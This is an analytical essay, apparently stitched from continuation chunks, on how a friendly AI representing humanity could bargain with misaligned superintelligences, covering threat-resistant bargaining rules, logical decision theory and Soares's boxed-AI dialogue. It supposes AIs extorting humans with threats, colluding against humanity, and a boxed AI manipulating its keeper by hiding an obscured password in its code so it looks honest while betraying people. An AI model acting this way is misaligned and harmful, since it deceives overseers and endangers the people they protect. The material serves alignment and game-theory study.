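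**Humans can flee.** Several equally strong AIs can each rob the people in their own territory but cannot rob one another. The game repeats indefinitely. If the local AI ever takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival. The local AI can avoid this by skimming, or taking only as much as people will tolerate. It never trades, because skimming gets it zinc without payment.

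Whether it skims or steals depends on its patience. Let G be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and L what it can still take in each later period after people have left. Let δ be its discount factor, the value to it now of a unit that it will receive one period later. Skimming is better if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ G + δL / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (G − T) / (G − L).

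Thompson ranks these payoffs without giving them values. If G is 100, T is 40 and L is 10, the AI skims as long as δ is at least two-thirds. At δ = 0.9, skimming forever is worth 400 to the AI and stealing is worth 190.

Thompson also assumes that the rival would take less than the local AI would by stealing everything. He suggests that the rival might, for example, want less zinc or be more benevolent. If every AI were equally greedy and impatient, people would have nowhere better to go.

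**A monopolist has a stake in human output.** In this case people cannot leave, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one of them dominates the rest. If the AI takes everything, people lose their reason to produce much and there is less to take later, so it may prefer to tax them. The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming, except that L is now what the AI can take from people who have stopped trying.

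Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on a country's output has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. A digital AI has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient enough to tax people rather than seize everything at once. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more. He admits that the same logic applies to slavery, since a patient slave-owner also feeds his slaves. Under the AI's tax, people get a share of what they produce but have no say in how large it is.

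**Humans withhold future output.** In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in what happens to people afterwards. Humans move first by choosing how much zinc to produce. The AI would steal a large stock, but if they produce only enough to live on, stealing is not worth the trouble. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they promise to make. People keep the promise because the AI would otherwise recover what it could by force.

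The AI will pay in advance for the zinc if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If the zinc would be worth 50 to it on arrival and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay as long as it values a unit on delivery at 0.6 or more of a unit now. Otherwise it ignores people, and they live at subsistence. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

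The strategy works only if people don't build up a stock worth stealing. Somebody has to organise that and guarantee delivery, which humanity's representative could do.

### If human output is worth little

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor flee from it. He leaves out the possibility that the AI could make better use of the resources that keep people alive. In a footnote, he uses comparative advantage to explain why a superior AI would still want people to make zinc, since it could spend its own time on something like interstellar engineering. The objections about land and copies apply to this argument too.

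Low output doesn't change the result in his first two cases as he sets them up. If G, T and L were all a thousand times smaller, the AI would still skim or tax whenever δ was at least two-thirds, because the condition depends only on their ratios. The result changes when the AI can also clear people away and use their land and energy itself.

Suppose that clearing people away costs 30 once and that their land and energy then yield 4 per period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, clearing them is worth 10 to the AI after costs, while taxing them is worth only 0.4 if output is a thousand times smaller than before. With δ at 0.5, the land and energy are worth only 8 in total, so the AI would not spend 30 to clear people away. A more patient AI therefore has more reason to get rid of people in this example, whereas patience protects them in Thompson's model.

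The first two cases no longer hold after this change. A monopolist has no reason to preserve a tax base that is worth less than the land it occupies, and a rival AI has no reason to take in refugees who would use more land and energy than their output was worth. Fleeing would help only if a rival wanted people for some other reason.

Withholding output fails in a different way. If the zinc were worth 20 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people were worth 30, the AI would not pay in advance, however patient it was. In Thompson's game, people would then live undisturbed at subsistence, which is much better than extinction. But the AI would leave them alone only because it had something better to do elsewhere. If it could do that and also use their land, it would have no reason to leave them alone.

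In all three cases, people whose work is worth little are safe only if the AI would lose more than it gained by removing them. Their safety would then depend on the damage a conflict would do to the AI, and little on what they produce.

Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might be able to bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to do so. But they would need to offer something the AI wanted, which would be especially hard if it needed nothing from them.

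## Threats, and bargaining rules built to resist them

Most of the examples so far set H's fallback at zero, because the worst S could do in them was take everything. But S could also threaten people with something they would dread more than extinction, and H might concede a great deal to prevent it.

Suppose S has three options. It can use the Earth for its own purposes, which is worth 100 to S and 0 to H. It can spare the Earth, which is worth 99 to S and 40 to H. Or it can harm people, which is worth 98 to S and −60 to H. H can't stop S from choosing any of these, but it can give S units that S wants and cannot take. There are reasons to doubt that H would have such units (see the discussion of what H could offer), so a later version of the example removes them.

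The total is highest, at 139, when S spares the Earth. S loses 1 unit by doing so and H gains 40, so both can end up better off if H compensates S. The amount of compensation depends on what they expect S to do if H offers none.

### Choosing the threats first

Nash's 1950 bargaining theory took as given the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) lets the parties' threats determine it. Each party first commits to a threat, an action it will take if they fail to agree. They then bargain as in the earlier theory, with the disagreement point set at what each would get if both carried out their threats. Each party chooses its threat with this later bargain in mind.

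Let M be the best total. If the parties can pay each other and value every unit equally, the formula for an even split of the surplus becomes:

H's share = (M + d_H − d_S) / 2

S gets the rest, so it gains as much by lowering H's fallback by one unit as by raising its own by one. If S threatens to use the Earth, S's fallback is 100 and H's is 0, and the deal gives S 119.5 and H 19.5. If S threatens to harm people, S's fallback is 98 and H's is −60, and the deal gives S 148.5 and H −9.5. S does better with the second threat because it lowers H's fallback by 60 and S's own by only 2.

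In that deal, S spares the Earth and H gives up 49.5 in return. H would have done better without a seat, because S would have had nobody to threaten and H would have got 0.

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, points out that Nash's model needs an umpire who enforces both contracts and threats. Nash acknowledged that, in general, "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". That is true of S, which would rather have 100 units from using the Earth than 98 from harming people. Without an umpire, H could ignore S's threat, as Mohan could ignore a threat by Aruna to burn down her own house. Reinhard Selten later refined the theory of equilibrium to exclude threats that whoever made them would not want to carry out when the time came.

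But superintelligences might not need an umpire. If S can show H code that will harm people unless H pays, and can't change that code afterwards, S has bound itself to its threat.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a simple way to calculate the result when payments are possible. (Ehud Kalai, one of the two, was also half of Kalai and Smorodinsky.) They split any two-person game into a cooperative part, in which both parties have the same payoff, and a competitive part, in which one party's gain is the other's loss. A party's *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, is the sum of two amounts:

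- half of the best joint total;
- half of the value of a zero-sum game in which each party tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

H's half of the total is 69.5. In the zero-sum game, S picks the option with the largest difference in its favour. The difference is 100 if S uses the Earth, 59 if S spares it and 158 if S harms people, so S picks harm and H gets −158/2 = −79. Adding 69.5 and −79 gives −9.5 again.

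The rule looks reasonable in Kalai and Kalai's own example. Two hot-dog sellers can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Their combined profit is highest, at $680, when the first takes the beach and the second takes the airport. If both go to the beach, the first makes $300 and the second $100. The CoCo value gives each seller half of the $680, then moves $100, half the difference between $300 and $100, from the second seller to the first. The first ends up with $440 and the second with $240, so the first pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

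Several theorists had reached this answer by different routes. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that when two parties have full information and can pay each other, all the major solutions that let them choose threats give the same result, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) defined a similar value for any number of players, so it would apply to twenty superintelligences as well as to two. It depends on what *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) calls the "threat power" of each possible group against everybody else.

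### Paying for the power to hurt

The worst the sellers can do is compete for customers, but S can do worse. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Diffractor objects that the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting others. If someone gains an option that costs them nothing to use and that you would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule entitles them to $500 from you, even if they never use it.

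In the Earth example, suppose that S's most harmful option still gives S 98 but leaves H at −h. H's CoCo value is then (41 − h) / 2, so each extra unit of harm that S learns to inflict lowers that value by half a unit. Once h passes 41, H does worse than if S had used the Earth, and if h were 600, H would get −279.5.

Nash's formula would favour H if H were better at extortion. Under that formula, the "dead hand" that Salib and Goldstein mention, which would destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover, raised H's share from 1 unit to 15. But S would probably be better at devising such threats, so a rule that ignores them would on the whole help the weaker side.

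Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from five axioms. The parties waste none of the available payoff. If one party's payoff is larger in every outcome, its value is larger too. Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value. Adding an option that only mixes existing ones doesn't change the values. Having more options never lowers a party's value. They defend the last axiom by imagining an arbiter, who would naturally reward people, or at least not punish them, for revealing more options.

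Diffractor rejects the last axiom. Suppose S could only harm people and H had a button that pays out the CoCo values, 148.5 to S and −9.5 to H. H would press it, because −9.5 is better than −60. If S then regains its other options, the axiom implies that it can't get less than before, so it still gets 148.5. Under the other axioms, removing the button doesn't change the result.

Diffractor thinks it is a mistake to treat the two versions of S alike. It might make sense to pay off something that can't help hurting you, but it makes less sense to pay off someone who has better things to do and picks the hurtful option only because you pay. An extra option can be a handicap, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel will win against any sensible opponent, but if the car had one, the opponent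 could insist that the driver take a turn at swerving.

### A fallback that both parties mean

Diffractor's first alternative keeps the even split but changes the disagreement point. Each party's fallback has to be its own best choice, given what the other would do, so neither is bluffing about what it will do if the talks fail. In the Earth example, S's best choice is to use the Earth, so the fallbacks are 100 for S and 0 for H. The surplus is 39, and H gets half of it, 19.5.

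Diffractor admits that many games have several such pairs of fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them, and that it isn't clear how to extend the rule to more than two parties. One commenter doubted that S's harshest threats are as empty as the rule assumes, since an agent that can commit to a policy in advance could commit to carrying them out. The commenter suggested using what actually happens when negotiations fail, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevents.

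Under the even split, a small change in S's preferences can also roughly double H's payoff. If sparing the Earth were worth 99.99 to S, H would get just under 20. If it were worth 100.01, S would spare the Earth anyway, and H would get 40 without giving anything in return.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), avoids the jump. Its simplest case is one-sided, like the Earth example. One party chooses what happens, and the other can only pay. Diffractor lists five axioms:

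1. Each party gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.
2. Adding or removing an option that duplicates others changes nothing.
3. The parties don't settle for an outcome that both could improve on.
4. The party that acts never loses by having more options.
5. Giving the parties buttons that destroy each other's payoffs, at no cost to whoever presses them, changes nothing.

The fourth axiom keeps the principle that Diffractor rejected in general, but only for the party that acts. The fifth makes the rule resistant to threats. Only one result satisfies all five axioms. If U1 is the payoff of the party that can only pay and U2 is the payoff of the party that acts, the payer gets max(U1 + U2) − max(U2) and the actor gets max(U2). The payer compensates the actor for giving up its favourite option and keeps the rest of the gain. H therefore gets 139 − 100 = 39, and S gets 100.

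With these numbers, the proof starts from a different game in which S can only press a special button, which gives S 100 and H 39, or spare the Earth, which gives S 99 and H 40. S can guarantee itself 100 by pressing the button, and H can guarantee itself 39 by refusing to pay. The total can't exceed 139, so S gets 100 and H gets 39.

Next, suppose S can destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By the fifth axiom, the outcome doesn't change. If S can then also use the Earth or harm people, the outcome still doesn't change, by the second axiom, because S could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the special button and destroying 39 of H's units, or by destroying 2 of its own units and 99 of H's.

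Finally, S loses the special button and the power to destroy, which leaves it with its three original options. Because S has lost options, it gets no more than 100 by the fourth axiom. It can still get 100 by using the Earth, so it gets exactly 100. H gets the remaining 39 because the parties waste nothing.

| Rule | H gets | S gets | H pays S | H gets if it cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | −9.5 | 148.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
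| Even split over S's own best choice | 19.5 | 119.5 | 20.5 | 0 |
| ROSE value | 39 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The figures 19.5 and 39 differ for the same reason that 1 and 2 did when S could seize 98 units. The even split treats using the Earth as S's disagreement payoff, while the ROSE value gives the same answer as treating it as an outside option that H only has to match. The ROSE value and the outside-option treatment give different answers when the acting party's best choice without a deal is worth little. One reader imagined a baker who can either hand over a finished loaf or throw it away. The ROSE value entitles him to only a cent, since he has no other use for the bread, so under that rule he would have to settle the price before baking.

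When both parties can act, the rule averages the two cases in which one party moves first and the other responds with its own best choice unless someone pays it to do otherwise. H's ROSE value is half the highest total payoff, plus half the difference between what H and S could each extract by moving first. This has the same form as the CoCo value, but being able to hurt the other party no longer counts as a gain in itself.

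Diffractor also applies the idea to ordinary bargains over a fixed total, where a worse fallback matters only if it changes how much the other party could demand. In the earlier example of a war that S would almost certainly win, S expected 97 units from fighting and H expected the equivalent of a 50-unit loss. Nash's formula, with war as the disagreement point, left H with nothing. Under ROSE, the most S could demand is 100 and the most H could demand is 3, so they meet halfway and H gets 1.5, a share that H's expected loss from war doesn't reduce.

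### When H has nothing to pay with

Now suppose that H can't pay. S uses the Earth, and H gets 0 under all three rules.

The CoCo formula assumes payments, but Nash's 1953 model also works without them. If S threatens to harm people, the two sides can bargain only over the probability that S spares the Earth. Nash's solution sets it at one quarter, which gives S 99.75. S does better by threatening only to use the Earth, because any agreement must then give it at least 100. Under the other two rules, H would have to compensate S for the 1 unit it loses by sparing the Earth, but H has nothing to offer.

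A threat-resistant rule therefore protects a weak party from extortion, but the party still needs something to offer. The rule does reduce how much the party must offer. An H with only 5 units to give could provide the 1 unit required under ROSE, but not the 20.5 or 49.5 required under the other rules. Those 5 units would still have to be something that S wanted and couldn't take.

### Agents that ignore threats

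H might not need S to accept any particular rule if it could refuse on principle to give in to threats. Logical decision theory (LDT) gives a reason to refuse, because an LDT agent considers how others will predict its behavior. If it gives in to threats, anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten it. If it never does, making a threat leaves the other party worse off. Proponents of LDT therefore expect LDT agents to ignore threats.

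This would work against H's threats as well as S's. One suggested threat is for people to promise to punish a misaligned AI later. In the few futures where people survived, they would run a huge number of copies of the AI and give a low reward to every copy that refused to share. The AI couldn't tell whether it was the original or one of the copies, so it might share to be safe.

The LDT reply is that this is a threat, because people would be spending resources to hurt the AI in order to change its behaviour. If giving in brings the AI about half of its maximum reward, and refusing brings all of it whenever nobody runs the copies, it should refuse. People would have to carry out the punishment knowing that it had failed, so they can't justify it by hoping that it works. If they would punish the AI whatever it did, it would gain nothing by sharing.

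This is a strong guess about such agents, not a theorem. An LDT agent's best policy depends on whom it expects to meet. If most other agents really punished refusals, even when punishing gained them nothing, giving in might be the better policy. The guess is that an LDT agent would more often meet agents that had altered themselves to look stubborn, and that these would get more out of an AI that gave in to stubbornness.

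It is harder to say which party is making the threat. In Chicken, a driver could announce that he will go straight and that he will treat the other driver's plan to do the same as a threat and ignore it. If both drivers do this, they crash. In the seizure example, S could likewise bind itself to seize the resources unless it got 99 of the 100 units, while H bound itself to refuse anything under 1.5. S would then get 98 and H nothing, and each could say that it had only refused to give in. Nobody has a good account of which party counts as having moved first.

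S's plan to use the Earth isn't a threat, because S wants the 100 units and would take them even if H didn't exist. H therefore has no extortion to resist.

### Would anyone adopt such a rule?

Diffractor considers the ROSE value resistant to threats but not immune. Its fifth axiom covers buttons that destroy the same amount whatever the victim does, but not actions that hurt the victim only if the victim makes certain moves. This gap doesn't matter in the Earth example, where H's only move is to pay. If H could also defend itself or hide people away, S might profit by finding a way to spoil only those responses. Its profit would depend on what it got out of the threat, not on how much the threat hurt H, which is still an improvement on the CoCo value. Diffractor has since reported another candidate that avoids the problem, but much about it remains to be checked.

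Some bargains also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties still have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor could not prove that a solution always exists when the parties can't make payments, and isn't satisfied with the axioms for the case where both can act. No one has an argument that rational agents would arrive at such a rule from more basic assumptions about how they choose.

That last gap matters most for H. In the Earth example, S gets 148.5 under the CoCo value and only 100 under ROSE, so it is unlikely to choose ROSE voluntarily. H could insist on paying no more than 1.01, and S would be slightly better off accepting. But S could equally insist on 20.5, and H would be much better off paying that than losing the Earth. The axioms describe a fair price but give S no reason to charge it. H might instead refuse an unfair price just often enough to make it unprofitable. The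 section on being predictable and cooperative explains this method.

Theorists continue to develop rules based on threats. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends Kohlberg and Neyman's approach to games that unfold over many moves, and proves that only one way of assigning values satisfies its axioms. One reader of Diffractor's posts saw no real problem with the CoCo value, and thought people dislike it partly out of empathy, which is already part of what they want, and partly out of morality, which reflects a bargain they are already in with one another.

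Superintelligences might still agree among themselves to ignore threats, since otherwise each would have to keep spending resources on new ways to hurt the others. But that reason applies only to parties that can hurt each other, so they could keep such an agreement while leaving humanity out of it.

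## What being predictable and cooperative earns

The original hope was that superintelligences would deal with H mainly because they could predict it and rely on its word, rather than because of threats it could make or goods it could sell. The sceptic's fourth premise, that this would give H no leverage, is close to right, but "predictable and cooperative" agents can fare very differently from one another.

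### A rock marked "cooperate"

Agents that use logical decision theory (LDT) can cooperate without anyone to enforce the deal, but Nate Soares argued in 2022 that they attach no value to cooperation as such. They cooperate when the other party's behaviour depends on theirs and cooperating gets them more of what they want. In his view, people who expect superintelligences to be considerate because they would use LDT misread the theory.

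The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in box B, and puts $1 million in box A only if it expects the agent to leave box B alone. An LDT agent takes only box A, which is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Soares then imagines a second predictor that fills both boxes regardless of what the agent will do. The LDT agent takes both boxes in this case, because leaving $1,000 behind would gain it nothing.

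The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which works like Salib and Goldstein's trade without a court. Each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. An LDT agent cooperates with a player whose choice will match its own, since it can then only get 3 or 1. But if the other player is a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, the LDT agent defects and gets 5, because the rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does.

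Computer scientists have written the rock as a program, CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Another program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) criticises FairBot for cooperating with CooperateBot, which it could safely exploit, and proposes an improvement, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against CooperateBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes defecting against unconditional cooperators as PrudentBot's main goal. Such proofs are one way for an AI to be believed. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

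CooperateBot is more predictable and more cooperative than FairBot, but with the payoffs above it gets 0 against PrudentBot, while FairBot gets 3. H would resemble CooperateBot if it agreed to anything, rather than just keeping its agreements. It helps both parties if S can predict that H will keep its side of a bargain. But if S can also predict that H will hand over whatever it has without a bargain, S has no reason to make one. People who try to build the most accommodating representative they can might end up with a CooperateBot.

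Soares allows one exception. Suppose that 10 per cent of the players an LDT agent meets are rocks, and the other 90 per cent cooperate only with agents that cooperate with both them and rocks. An agent that exploits rocks gets 5 from each rock and 1 from everyone else, or 1.4 on average. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 every time. With these payoffs, cooperating with rocks gives a higher average once more than half the players punish agents that exploit rocks, provided that those players can find out how an agent treats rocks.

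Soares doubts that the real population looks like this. He sees nothing virtuous in cooperating with a rock, and expects few powerful agents to punish anyone for exploiting one. He also thinks an AI would weigh the agents it meets by their resources. If careless humans are about to give it half of the reachable universe, its other trading partners combined probably wouldn't have enough to persuade it to refuse.

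That reply is weaker when the stakes are small. Suppose S could gain 1 unit by cheating H and expects to gain 20 units by trading with other superintelligences. S would do better to spare H if cheating lost it more than a twentieth of that trade. Even so, the others would need a reason to care how S treats H. They can protect themselves by cooperating conditionally, which doesn't require them to defend anyone who doesn't do the same. Some might care anyway. The section on why the strong might give a share they do not owe considers aliens or simulators who reward kindness.

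### The AI in the box

H would be in a much better position if it controlled something that S needed, such as S's release. Soares imagines a dialogue in which his opponent has a paperclip-making AI confined to a computer, the "box", and proposes to let it out in return for half the universe. The AI gets nothing if it stays inside, so both sides seem to gain.

Soares expects the AI to hack or manipulate its keeper. If it can't, he expects an institution to overrule the keeper and release the AI because a competitor is close behind. But he sets both problems aside to focus on a third, which is that the keeper must be able to tell whether this particular AI will honor the deal.

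Suppose the keeper reads the AI's code, doesn't fully understand it, and estimates a 50 per cent chance that the AI will hand over the promised half of the universe. The keeper's expected share is a quarter of the universe, which is more than the keeper hopes to get from the next AI, so the keeper opens the box. But the keeper would also have opened it for a traitor that looked the same. Once free, the AI can work out that its release didn't depend on whether it would keep its promise, and that betraying the keeper would leave it with the whole universe instead of half.

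An honest AI would want its keeper to be able to see that it was honest, but a dishonest one has an even stronger reason to look honest. Soares gives the example of an AI that keeps a few parts of its code hard to understand and hides a password in one of them. The keeper understands most of the code, finds it reassuring and assumes the rest is just complex. Another superintelligence can find the password, and the AI cooperates only with those that can, so it can cheat its keeper while its peers still trust it.

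Soares thinks a superintelligence could become so sure the keeper hadn't understood it that it would have no reason to give the keeper even one star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, just in case. It would need evidence equivalent to about eighty coin tosses, and it could study how the keeper's brain worked and which parts of the code the keeper never looked at. The keeper's approval counts only if the keeper would have refused to release this AI had it been a traitor. It makes no difference that keepers in general approve trustworthy AIs more often than treacherous ones.

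Even if the keeper can read the AI perfectly, two more problems remain. The keeper has to check how large a share the AI is promising and describe what people want in terms an alien mind will interpret correctly. Soares thinks anyone who could do all this could probably build a friendly AI and would not need the bargain.

H is already a friendly AI by assumption, which removes most of these obstacles. It is no easier to manipulate than its peers, and it can find the password, check the size of the promised share and specify what humans want. But it can't make its own verdict matter. If a company or government will release S anyway to keep up with a competitor, S has no reason to offer H anything in return for its approval.

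Soares points out that the next misaligned AI could still undercut the keeper if other teams are using similar methods and aren't far behind. Suppose H wants 50 units for releasing S, while a rival AI that expects to be free within a month would release S for 20. S can wait, so H has to come down to about 20, or to about 5 if a third AI asks for that.

But competition can also help H. In another of Soares's examples, the keeper refuses to run a boxed AI again unless it writes the code for a friendly AI that will spend only 0.1 per cent of the universe on paperclips. If the first AI refuses, the keeper stores it and tries another. H would get 99.9 units out of 100. An equally honest and competent H got 1 or 2 units when S could seize 98. H gains so much here because S gets nothing if it refuses, and H can get this deal only while S is still in the box.

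Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, disputes Soares's conclusion, expecting AI to improve slowly enough for people to keep understanding it and thinking that escape from a box is harder than Soares assumes. Noosphere89 also hopes that research on getting AIs to reveal what they know will make human decisions depend on an AI's real intentions. These points would help a human keeper but add little to what H can do. The same post claims that humans and misaligned AIs would split an infinite multiverse evenly because there are infinitely many of each. A commenter replied that infinities don't divide that way, and that one group could still carry more weight than the other.

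Another critic objects that Soares mostly discusses whether a misaligned AI would give people half the universe, when the live question is whether it would give them something like a millionth or a trillionth of its resources. Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks Soares overlooked the best version of the simulation argument. Both objections are fair, but they concern hopes for a small gift or a payment from elsewhere, so they don't show that S would owe H anything for being cooperative.

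Whether S uses LDT doesn't matter much either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who consider only what their actions cause can also cooperate conditionally, for example by running a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* also distinguishes two problems that are often called cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. In a negotiation over 100 units, many agreements are better for both parties than none, but the parties prefer different ones. A FairBot can solve the first problem, but it can't determine whether H should accept 40 units.

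*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a rule for the second problem. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who looks only at the consequences of accepting will take $1, and a proposer who knows this will offer $1. Such a proposer will offer $9 to a responder who predictably refuses anything less. When both players reason this way, each tries to commit before the other, and neither has an obvious advantage.

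Yudkowsky suggests that the responder decide what would be fair, accept any offer at least that good, and accept worse offers only some of the time. If the responder always refused worse offers, two players who disagreed slightly about what was fair, one thinking $5 and the other $4.99, would both get nothing. Always accepting such offers would encourage them, so the responder accepts them just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

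If S and H are dividing 100 units, 50–50 is fair and S proposes to keep 60, H should accept with a probability just under 5/6. S then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 units, which is what a fair offer would have got it. Greedier proposals need more frequent refusals:

| S proposes to keep | H accepts with a probability just under | H's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 |
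| 80 | 63% | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 |

H loses more by this than S does, so H goes only as far as it needs to in order to remove S's reason for making unfair offers.

People are harsher on low offers. In experiments that Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted 79 per cent of offers of $4 out of $10 but only 45 per cent of offers of $3, so a proposer who tried to keep $7 would get $3.15 on average. Responders accepted $2 far more often when the experimenter prohibited higher offers than when the proposer could have offered more. They seem to have been reacting to the proposer's choice and not just to the amount.

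Yudkowsky gives one reason why such harshness could make sense. Suppose you accept $3 with a probability of 70 per cent, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while some other responders, called "doves", accept it 90 per cent of the time. If more than 1 in 14 responders are doves and the proposer can't tell who they are, offering $3 earns the proposer more than offering $5. Everyone else then has to refuse more often to make low offers unprofitable. H has an interest in showing S that it isn't a dove.

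### When S can take 98 units after a refusal

The calculation changes if S has a fallback. Suppose that S can seize 98 units after a refusal, that its fair share is 99, and that it demands 99.5. If H accepts with probability p, S expects 99.5p + 98(1 − p), which is at most 99 only if p is at most 2/3. When p is 2/3, H expects a third of a unit. If H mistakenly ignored the fallback and accepted with probability 99/99.5, S would expect 99.49 from the unfair demand, which is more than its fair share.

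In this example, H has to refuse a third of the time to stop S from taking an extra half-unit. If S had no fallback and demanded 50.5 instead of 50, H would have to refuse only 1 per cent of the time, because S would lose 50.5 units with each refusal. When S can seize 98, it loses only 1.5. H must therefore be willing to let the talks fail more often when S needs H less.

However stubborn H is, the limit of 2 units still applies. Refusal can protect H's share of a surplus but can't create a surplus.

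For people, a refusal might mean extinction. If S responds sensibly to H's rule, H never has to refuse, because S gains nothing by demanding more than 99. But S might sincerely disagree about what is fair. Under Esteban and Sákovics's method, in which strength also decides how the parties split what a fight would waste, S could claim at least 99.96. To make that demand unprofitable by H's standard of fairness, H would have to reject it almost half the time. Many people would rather accept the remaining 0.04 units for certain, especially if that were enough to live on.

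*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* also doubts that S would respond sensibly. H sets its rule regardless of what S demands, because S could otherwise exploit it. S might reason the same way and commit to a large demand before considering H's rule, expecting most parties to give in. Even capable agents might not learn to avoid this, since they could learn from different opponents and reach different conclusions.

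The same essay discusses a gentler method of Yudkowsky's, in which a party that rejects an offer makes a counteroffer that is worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If both sides keep doing this, they reach a deal that wastes something but avoids a fight. In the essay's example, a misaligned AI called Clippy refuses to use this method with a friendly AI called Friendly. Clippy expects Friendly to back down without a fight, and a fight wouldn't hurt Clippy much anyway. It also worries that if it agreed to the method, Friendly would no longer have to fear a fight and would start by demanding more.

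Friendly could promise that its opening demand would be the same either way. Its reliability would help here, but Clippy would have to be sure what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder to verify than whether Friendly has kept a promise.

### A negotiator who cannot concede

Schelling's remark that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate" applies to a representative who would take 0.04 units over extinction. American officials negotiating a tariff agreement are in the position of his representative with fixed instructions when a law limits what they can accept. Without such a law, their partners may expect them to give way at the end. Union leaders can similarly limit themselves by convincing their members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less. If the company then offers $1.60, the leaders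 can truthfully say that they cannot accept it.

Schelling had this idea as a graduate student. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls seeing it confirmed repeatedly in foreign-aid and military negotiations while he worked for the Marshall Plan.

H's faithfulness is a handicap, as its diminishing returns were, because S knows that an agent which mainly wants humans to survive will settle for little. The people H represents could help by instructing it to refuse unfair offers at set rates, writing those instructions into code that S can read, and making them impossible to change in time. S could then predict H's behavior just as well as before, but would expect it to refuse unfair offers at those rates.

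S might bypass H and tell people directly that it will seize everything unless they change H's instructions. Schelling noticed the same weakness in his house buyer's bet, because the seller could find whoever had taken the bet and pay them a little to cancel it. H can therefore hold its position only as long as the people who instruct it resist such threats, unless they too have given up the power to change their minds.

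An agent that never refuses is the opposite of Schelling's negotiator. S knows it will accept any offer, even a thousandth of a unit or nothing. If H is cooperative in this sense, its share of the 2 units falls to zero, and even the strongest rule for dividing a surplus fairly makes no difference, because H will never enforce it.

Being believed could even give H an advantage if others were less believable. Schelling imagines a country where some people belong to a cult whose members can never break a promise made with the words "cross my heart". If everyone knows who belongs, only members can make believable final offers. If H could bind itself in this way and S couldn't, H could get nearly all of the 2 units. But superintelligences that can read code could presumably all bind themselves in this way, which brings back the danger of clashing commitments.

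### What S saves by trusting H

Reliability can also add to the surplus by saving S the resources it would spend on checking. If S had to spend half a unit making sure that H kept its side of the deal, the surplus of 2 units would shrink to 1.5, and an even split would give H 0.75 instead of 1. If checking took more than 2 units, there would be no deal without trust. Even then, reliability could not be worth more than 1 unit to H unless it also gave S something new.

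Acting as a go-between might do that. Imagine two superintelligences, A and B, that could gain 10 units from an agreement but don't trust each other. Neither wants to show the other its code, in case it reveals a weakness. H could inspect both and tell each whether the other will keep its word. If they had no other way to agree, an even three-way split would give H about 3.3 units. This would be an exception to the sceptic's fourth premise, because A and B would lose H's reliability if they left H out.

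Schelling describes a related service. In his example, a bet would work as a commitment if the person who took it belonged to an institution whose business depended on never renegotiating. Such an institution could sell this service to anyone who needed to make a binding commitment, and humanity might do the same for superintelligences. Being weak could help, since humanity couldn't easily steal something that two stronger parties had left in its care, but either of them could take it by force.

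*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows how being easy to read can help a party in its own negotiations. In its model, one side claims resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly, as when one country builds something on a disputed island and another has to judge whether it is a military base. The responder must sometimes reject the claim, because a claimant who never faced rejection would take more and more. This leads to conflict even when both sides know each other's preferences, and conflict becomes more likely the less clearly the responder can see the claim. Assuring the responder that the claim is modest doesn't help, because a claimant who wanted too much would say the same.

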